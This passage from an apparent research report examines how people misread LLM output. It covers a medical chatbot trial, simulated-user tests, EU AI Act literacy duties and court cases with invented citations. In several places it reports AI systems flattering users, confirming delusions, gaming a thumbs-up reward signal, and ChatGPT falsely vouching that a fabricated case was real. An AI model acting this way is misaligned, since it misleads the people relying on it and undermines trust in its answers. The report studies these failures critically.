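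The scoring exaggerates the second loss. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list could only help. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been about twice as likely to be marked correct, without understanding her illness any better.

### What users left out

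Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be between about 35% and 70%.

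Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told her to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second participant left out "suddenly", but she had no way of knowing that this word mattered more than the others, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started. The symptoms she did report also fit meningitis, another emergency on the doctors' list.

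Some users narrowed the conversation by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with the user. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, a chatbot recommended that someone in the UK call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. A few users noticed such errors and redirected the conversation, as one did when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone.

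### What users did not carry over

34.0% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users finally listed. Random choice from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

If everything users listed came from the chatbot, these averages imply that they kept about 68% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.3. That is half the sensitivity of participants in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment. Some users must have listed ideas of their own, so the true d′ could be higher or lower.

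The trial can't show why users dropped good suggestions. Users may have disbelieved the suggestions, forgotten them or missed them in a long reply. When the researchers asked for reasons, two users appeared to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had held back a symptom to see whether the chatbot's suggestions would fit it, which is a sensible check but can make the answer worse.

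### The people without a chatbot

The control group's odds of listing a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers contained a relevant condition, just under half of the control group's did. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities.

The four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in 43.0% of cases overall, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Working alone, the models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average, so a user who always followed their advice would still have been wrong about 44% of the time. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and also found a modest gap, with LLMs choosing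 the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and lay people in 47% to 62%.

Bean and colleagues conclude in a summary for the public that "people are better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this for naming a condition but not for deciding where to seek care, and that decision probably matters more to a patient's safety. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once per scenario, whereas at home they could give up on it and open the NHS website. They were also healthy people paid £2.25 to act out common illnesses that many would have recognised anyway. A frightened patient might describe her symptoms more fully than they did, or much less clearly.

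People who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group but had no way of knowing it. They were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical questions.

### Why tests without people missed it

Developers usually check a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on these questions with its users' performance in the scenarios and found the two largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

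A cheaper substitute for a trial is to have a second LLM play the patient. The researchers also tried this, using GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their choices also varied much too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

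Simulated patients would still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as people. The researchers fitted a line predicting people's scores from the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model.

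Simulated users also fall short in other fields. *ConvApparel* (2026) tested them in conversations about shopping for clothes, and a program trained to tell simulated users from real ones identified nearly all of the simulated conversations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated users were too cooperative, answered more accurately than real people and differed less between groups. These faults would hide the losses in the Oxford trial, because a cooperative patient who knows too much will mention that the headache came on suddenly.

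In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics by talking to an LLM. How well the LLM did alone did not predict how well people did with it, so the Oxford result is not limited to medicine. Simulated users may partly fix the problem. When Chang and colleagues trained one on some of the real conversations, its estimates for new questions correlated much better with people's results. A developer would still need real people to supply the conversations, and might need new conversations when the model or the task changed.

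### A result that both camps can use

Readers seem to take the trial as support for whichever remedy they already favoured. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, introduced the findings by remarking that "a tool is only as valuable as its user". The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes instead that chatbots must get much better at asking the right questions.

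Better AI literacy or a better chatbot could help with either failure. People could learn to describe their symptoms more fully, or the chatbot could ask about them. People could also learn to weigh several possible conditions, or the chatbot could say which is most likely and which is most dangerous. The trial didn't test any of these remedies, but we can use its figures to estimate what each might achieve. The first row of this table is roughly GPT-4o's result, and the other rows show invented improvements. The table assumes that users get every relevant condition from the chatbot.

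| Case | Chatbot names a relevant condition | User then lists it | Final answers that contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| Fuller information reaches the chatbot | 95% | 53% | 50% |
| Users choose better among suggestions | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| Both | 95% | 80% | 76% |

Fixing just one of the two breaks would only bring chatbot users about level with the control group, who had no chatbot, so both need fixing for the chatbot to be clearly worth using.

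A ranking could also do harm. If the chatbot has been told only half the symptoms, its first choice may be wrong, and the puzzle experiments suggest that many people would accept it. Chatbots therefore need to get fuller information from users before a ranking is added.

### Chatbots that ask first

Doctors have long relied on questioning patients to make a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read a referral letter, questioned the patient and wrote down a diagnosis. In 66 of 80 cases, this matched their final diagnosis after further examination and tests.

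The best evidence that a chatbot does better when it asks questions comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the questions doctors learn to ask, such as where the pain is, when it began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. Each version then listed possible diagnoses.

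The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the one that let the user lead. The right diagnosis was among the first five in about 78% of cases with the standard questions and 72% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that engineering can repair the first break, with some reservations. About 40,000 people enrolled, but most never completed a conversation, only 1,228 reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed just 517 of those cases. If people with vague complaints were more likely to abandon a long interview, the interviewing versions would look better than they are.

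One of the successful versions asked every user the same questions. A person could learn those questions, or keep them on a card by the medicine cabinet, and type the answers into any chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works as well. A chatbot that asks the questions itself also reaches people who have never seen the card.

*SymptomAI* doesn't show whether users drew the right conclusion from the chatbot's list of diagnoses, because Breda and colleagues scored only the list. A list of five diagnoses may even make choosing harder. Even the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed far more wrong diagnoses when they saw a list of five.

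Users don't seem to mind the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and they valued the questions even when the answer came several turns later. But these findings are based on ratings, and Theta's users also gave high ratings to a design that led them to accept more wrong answers.

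### Has the gap narrowed?

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when it had all the details, so extra knowledge could add little. To help users more, a newer model would have to get more of those details from the user or present its answer better. *SymptomAI* doesn't settle this, because it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an old model.

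Research on newer products often leaves out the user. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes what that figure means. In its tests, more natural wording raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and forcing the model to choose between A, B, C and D caused failures in some cases. Neither study shows how patients would fare, because researchers chose which symptoms to put in the prompt.

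Outside health care, trials with somewhat newer models have found similar difficulties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners doing laboratory work used LLMs heavily but struggled to get accurate, specific answers from them, and over several weeks they came to think the LLMs had helped them less. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best LLM alone beat beginners using LLMs on most tests, but on one exam the beginners using LLMs did better than any LLM alone.

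No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models. The closest may be Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. The researchers compared lay people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with others using a search engine. According to Veeva's copy of the registration, they also planned comparisons with the model alone and with doctors, and asked participants for a first guess before getting any help. Those guesses would show how often people gave up a right answer after using the chatbot, which the Oxford trial couldn't measure. The researchers do not seem to have published their results yet.

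## What records of everyday use show

People in the Oxford trial acted out an illness for a small fee, and researchers chose the questions in most of the other experiments too. Records of everyday use cover people who wanted an answer for their own purposes. They are good evidence of what goes wrong in practice, but they only weakly show which remedy would have prevented it, because nobody assigned these people at random to a lesson or a model, and it is often unclear which of the AI's answers were right.

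### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the version on 28 April.

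OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

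A made-up example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. At 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the thumbs signal's weight is above one third.

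OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went by the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. The company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, as a former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out to Fortune (2025). That guidance did little to counter a training reward that favoured sycophancy.

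OpenAI responded quickly, changing the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future releases. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

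No course could have reached 500 million people in a day, so the episode is good evidence of how fast engineering can work. But engineering also caused the fault, and OpenAI hadn't announced the change in advance. Someone who had learned over several months how far to trust ChatGPT's praise had no way of knowing that it had become less reliable.

The episode also gives conflicting evidence about whether users notice flattery. The early users approved of the model, but others complained within days. Perhaps flattery is easier to spot in a stranger's conversation than in one's own. The complaints probably helped people who hadn't noticed the flattery, because OpenAI was watching user feedback when it decided to act. If so, a few critical readers can protect many others. The teaching trials couldn't detect this benefit because they tested each reader separately.

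Anthropic wrote in 2026 that sycophantic behaviour had declined from one generation of models to the next but hadn't disappeared. The company was describing its own work, though, and a model that flatters less on a test may still flatter the people who most want it to.

### Thumbs up for a false belief

In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI rated flattering replies as better and trusted them more. In "Who's in Charge?" (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for the same preference in real conversations with Claude, as part of a larger study of how chatbots can distort people's judgement.

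Four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs ("reality distortion") or moral judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called this risk "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely see whether harm had followed.

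The researchers had models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. The table gives the approximate rates Anthropic published.

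| Could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the observed rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion. The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

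Reality distortion most often began when the user proposed a theory and Claude agreed with it, and seldom with an invented fact. In one group of conversations, people who suspected they were under surveillance described technical glitches or coincidences, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". They then built a larger theory on that answer and asked again. Users seldom tested these beliefs against reality. A lesson on spotting false citations would hardly help them, because the false claim comes from the user.

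Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. The share fell below average only when there were signs that users had made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. Some of these users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written.

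These ratings help explain what went wrong with GPT-4o. Someone who believes a false answer can't mark it down for being false, so her thumbs-up rewards the answer that misled her. A developer can learn from her regret only if she discovers the mistake and comes back to report it. The evidence is limited because people who press the buttons may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer.

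The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's own training signals discouraged disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times. A preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, then selected the answers it rated highest. These were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering answer even when a better one was available, which leaves developers some room for improvement.

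In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could happen even if sycophancy was declining. If a model became half as likely to flatter people about their private lives, but three times as many people asked it about them, the number of flattering answers would rise by half. An increase in personal conversations can't fully explain the change, though, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or that different people may have started giving ratings.

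### Can users be warned?

Anthropic concludes that changes to the model are unlikely to solve the problem and that user education is "an important complement". This is plausible, since users often asked for the answers that misled them. But the conclusion is also convenient for the company, and the study didn't test user education. Anthropic describes Claude as "obliging rather than redirecting" these users, and a developer can train a model to redirect them.

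Some users have written their own warnings. "So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT" (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is for people who believe they have awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. It explains that a model readily takes on whatever role a long conversation suggests. Another post, "Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real" (2025), advises people who think they have made a discovery to ask a different model for a critical assessment in a new conversation.

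This advice is sensible because the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study usually grew during a conversation, and a new conversation doesn't contain the earlier agreement. The lesson on sycophancy-proof prompts in Koyuturk and colleagues' trial relied on a similar idea and had mixed results. Nobody appears to have tested whether the posts change anyone's mind. The posts also have to reach people who are looking for confirmation, and people who suspect they need such a guide are probably in less danger than those who don't.

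### When the work looks finished

Most conversations with Claude are about more ordinary things, such as code and documents. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured how carefully people handle them, using 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A Claude model recorded whether the user in each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, at least once. The behaviours come from a list of 24 that Anthropic developed with Dakan and Feller, the academics behind its AI Fluency course. The other 13 happen outside the chat window.

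In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. These conversations showed an average of 2.67 of the other ten behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in them were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to continue the conversation after the first reply and challenge Claude's answers.

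But some of this pattern comes from how the study measures behaviour, since nobody can question an answer without sending another message, and a longer conversation gives a user more chances to show any of the behaviours. The study doesn't show that telling people to send more messages would make them more critical. The user who kept asking Claude to confirm her theory about surveillance was also building on earlier replies.

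In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but did less checking of the result:

| User behaviour | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
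| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

Perhaps a finished appearance discourages doubt, much as Theta's explanations did. The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, given more than 1,200 such conversations, but Anthropic mentions other explanations. A programmer can test code by running it, which the chat doesn't record, and facts matter less in the design of a web page than in a legal analysis. A fairer comparison would plant errors in the same content, show it to people as either a plain reply or a polished document, and count how many errors they caught.

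The index also covered only conversations with several exchanges, so it provides little information about people who take the first answer and leave, who may be the most likely to accept a wrong answer. It gives users the same credit for challenging a correct answer as for challenging a wrong one, so it measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

### Studying one's own product

Outsiders don't have access to millions of private conversations with Claude, so these studies wouldn't exist without Anthropic. The company also published unflattering results and released its classification prompts so that other developers can repeat the disempowerment study. But it decided what to measure, and readers can't examine the conversations. They also can't assume that users of other chatbots behave the same way.

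Another weakness is that Claude was used to judge conversations with Claude. Models from the same developer tend to share mistakes, so a mistake that leads one Claude model to give an answer may also lead another to approve it. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with those of people and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a judge who called every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

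Above all, the logs don't show what users do after a conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief, but they expect the true figure to be higher, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot what happened next. A user who rang a doctor afterwards would look the same in the logs as one who followed bad advice.

### Invented cases in court

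Court records do show what happened after the AI answered. When a lawyer files an AI's answer, an opponent with a strong motive to find mistakes reads it, and a judge may then rule on it in public. In the first famous example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a ChatGPT-written submission that cited fictional cases. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The judge fined them $5,000.

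The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. In England, the regulator of solicitors had also warned them about invented content in November 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, had told its members in January 2024 not to take AI output on trust.

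The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes how, despite these warnings, a trainee barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. She was working with a legal charity and had written a claim against a London council for a man who needed housing. One of the five citations carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and asked for copies, the reply, which the trainee had drafted, referred to "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the legal charity to pay £2,000 each.

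The charity had not usually checked the citations its barristers supplied, and its staff at first thought the problem was a few wrong reference numbers. They now have to check every citation. The High Court confirmed that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, even if someone else did the research. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, since guidance had already been available. According to the New Law Journal (2025), neither the trainee nor a lawyer in a second case heard with hers would face contempt proceedings.

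*Ayinde* is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests. The trainee denied using AI for her research but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judge who imposed the costs said he couldn't determine whether she had used AI. If the summaries misled her, she was in a similar position to the people in Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, who saw an AI answer without asking for one. A lesson about chatbots won't protect readers who don't know they are reading AI output.

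### Two thousand cases out of how many?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases worldwide. It listed 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), and Charlotin had counted 1,352 by April 2026. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software.

The total grew more than tenfold in 15 months, but the pace seems to have been fairly steady, at about four new entries a day until April and four or five a day afterwards. Lawyers and the public were probably using AI more and more, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen. The number of entries also depends on how hard people look. Charlotin told the American broadcaster NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found, and judges who have read about invented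 citations are more likely to look for them.

People without a lawyer account for most of the American cases, according to a passage Willison quoted on his blog. They have had no legal training and may never have seen the professional warnings. The database therefore can't show that thousands of lawyers knew the risk and ignored it, although some certainly did. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge in 2026 told one lawyer that ignorance was "no longer an excuse", fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

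The most important missing number is how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it doesn't track other uses of AI in court. Suppose that a fifth of AI-assisted drafts contain an invented citation. Then 2,000 faulty drafts would reach a court if lawyers produced a million AI-assisted drafts and caught 99% of the faulty ones, or if they produced 100,000 and caught 90%. The database would look the same in both cases, even though lawyers in the second missed faulty drafts at ten times the rate.

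Tests of legal research tools suggest that lawyers have many errors to catch. These tools search a legal database and base their answers on what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. At the 17% rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty answer, assuming errors are independent.

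Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it, so these rates don't show how often the tools invent cases. The rates also need some care because some questions contained false premises meant to test the tools, and the products have changed since the 2024 tests. Still, a lawyer can't assume that an answer is right just because it comes from a specialist product. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal publishers, among those named in the court cases.

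Fabricated citations are the most common error in those cases, followed by errors such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But that order may reflect which errors are easiest to catch. An opponent can discover in a minute that a case isn't in any database, but she has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Court records therefore probably miss many more misrepresented precedents than fabricated ones.

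A program that looked up every citation before a lawyer could file would have flagged all five fake cases in *Ayinde*, however tired or inexperienced the user was. It would have missed another mistake in the same document, because the statute involved is real. The trainee wrote that the law "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews his case, but the statute says only that the council "may" do so.

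## How law divides the duty between makers and users

Courts fine lawyers who cite invented cases because lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations. Most people who misread a chatbot have no such duty, so lawmakers have had to decide who should protect them. Laws show whom a society expects to act, though they are poor evidence of which remedy works. European lawmakers recently changed their minds about how much to demand of organisations that use AI.

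### Five versions of Article 4

Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. According to Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the article began to apply on 2 February 2025. It originally required both groups to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but the Act didn't define how much was sufficient.

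In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed removing this duty from organisations. The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments vote. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document from May 2026, sets out their competing versions. The table summarises these along with the original and final texts.

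| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Providers and deployers | Do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among staff |
| Commission | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to do this |
| Council | The Commission and member states | Encourage it, with recommendations from an EU board |
| Parliament | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of staff literacy |
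| Final | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of staff literacy |

The Council would have made AI literacy measures voluntary for most organisations. Parliament would have kept a binding duty but dropped the requirement to aim for a sufficient level of literacy. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mostly follows Parliament. In force since 27 July 2026, it requires providers and deployers to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy of their ...", but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

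Organisations must still consider what their staff already know and where they will use the AI, so a hospital should presumably do more than a bakery. But a regulator can now ask little more than whether an organisation did something suitable. An employer who handed out a short text like the one in the Estonian trial could probably claim to have taken a measure, although there was no sign that the text made students better judges of AI answers. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether staff knew enough, but that wording was also vague, so the change may matter less in practice than the new wording suggests.

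### Whom the duty leaves out

Besides staff, Article 4 covers "other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems on their behalf", such as contractors. It doesn't cover the public. A bank must support the AI literacy of a clerk who uses a chatbot to answer customers, but not that of the customers. OpenAI must do the same for its employees, but not for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. A father who asks a chatbot about his daughter's fever isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition of the term excludes personal use.

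The Act's definition of AI literacy is broader than the duty in Article 4. The definition, quoted on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page, includes the skills and knowledge of "affected persons", such as someone whose loan application a bank has scored with an AI system. Article 4 only requires the bank to consider such people when it decides what its staff should learn. Parliament wanted the Commission and member states to encourage literacy among the general population, but the negotiators left that out of the article.

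Article 4 would therefore not have covered most of the people in the studies of everyday use. The participants in the Oxford trial were playing patients at home, and the people whose theories GPT-4o praised were mostly using it for themselves. It would cover doctors and lawyers in the EU who use AI at work, but they already have a professional duty to check their work.

### What makers must do

Three other articles of the AI Act deal with how people understand AI systems. Providers have to comply with them mainly through design and documentation.

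| Article | What providers must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give deployers of high-risk systems the information they need to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |

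The earlier of the two dates for high-risk systems applies to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. The dates were pushed back mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a commercial guide, gives 2 December 2026 as the new date for labelling it.

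Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that give a system's accuracy and describe known circumstances in which it could cause harm. These instructions help a hospital choose a product, but a doctor can't tell from an average accuracy figure which recommendations to doubt.

Article 14 comes closest to the research on misreading. A high-risk system must allow the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, or "automation bias". A provider could try to do this with a sentence in the manual or something like the Lahore traffic light, and the experiments suggest these would have very different effects. The article doesn't mention the opposite danger, under-reliance, so a provider might seem to comply by making overseers suspicious of every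 recommendation.

Deployers share this work, because Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence and training. This duty is stricter than Article 4, and the Council cited it when arguing for a voluntary approach elsewhere. But the duty will apply no earlier than Articles 13 and 14.

A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so of these three articles, only Article 50 covers the lawyer's search for cases or the parent's question about a dose. People who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, just as Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program. The notice is more useful when people could mistake a company's customer service chatbot for a person.

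The 2026 regulation also has a much stronger design rule for a different harm. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, the kind of image behind the Grok scandal. A provider breaks the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and it hasn't taken reasonable precautions, which could include training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make such images. The AI Act has no equivalent ban on chatbots that foreseeably invent court cases. Such a ban would be hard to write because every current chatbot makes some confident errors.

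### The evidence behind the change

The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, call developing AI literacy "crucial". They justify the weaker duty by citing stakeholders' experience and data on the burden of compliance, especially for small businesses. The Commission's proposal also called the general duty "ineffective", but the final version doesn't. Neither version's recital on literacy cites a study of whether trained staff accept fewer wrong answers.

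According to a text on IPEX, a site where the EU's parliaments share documents, the Commission drew on consultations that included a public call for evidence, a "reality check" on how the rules were working, and a panel of small and medium-sized businesses. A business can report how many hours its training took, but it can't report whether its employees now catch more errors unless it has tested them. The duty had applied for less than ten months when the Commission proposed to remove it, which left little time to find out.

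The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the amendments to its digital laws as "technical in their nature". The Commission therefore saw no need for a formal impact assessment. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected that decision because it considered the changes far-reaching. AK Europa objected to the whole package, and its objection is not evidence that the literacy duty worked.

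The four trials of teaching people to read LLM answers could not have supported the original duty either, because they all appeared after lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024. Lawmakers could have learned more by introducing the duty in stages and comparing how staff at organisations that started early and late judged the same AI answers.

### When a warning is not enough

American courts mostly apply product-liability law after someone has been hurt, when they ask whether the product was defective. Many consult the Restatements of Torts, which are non-binding summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

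The rule on warnings changed between the second and third Restatements. Under comment j to section 402A of the second, a seller who gave an adequate warning could assume that people would read and follow it. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* explains that this protected manufacturers. Under comment l to section 2 of the third, published in 1998, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the danger in place. *Remove Child Before Washing*, a law article, finds an obvious conflict between the two comments and quotes the new rule: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design."

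Comment l says that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. This reasoning resembles the hierarchy of controls in factories and fits the experiment in which a small warning icon didn't reduce trust in false health advice.

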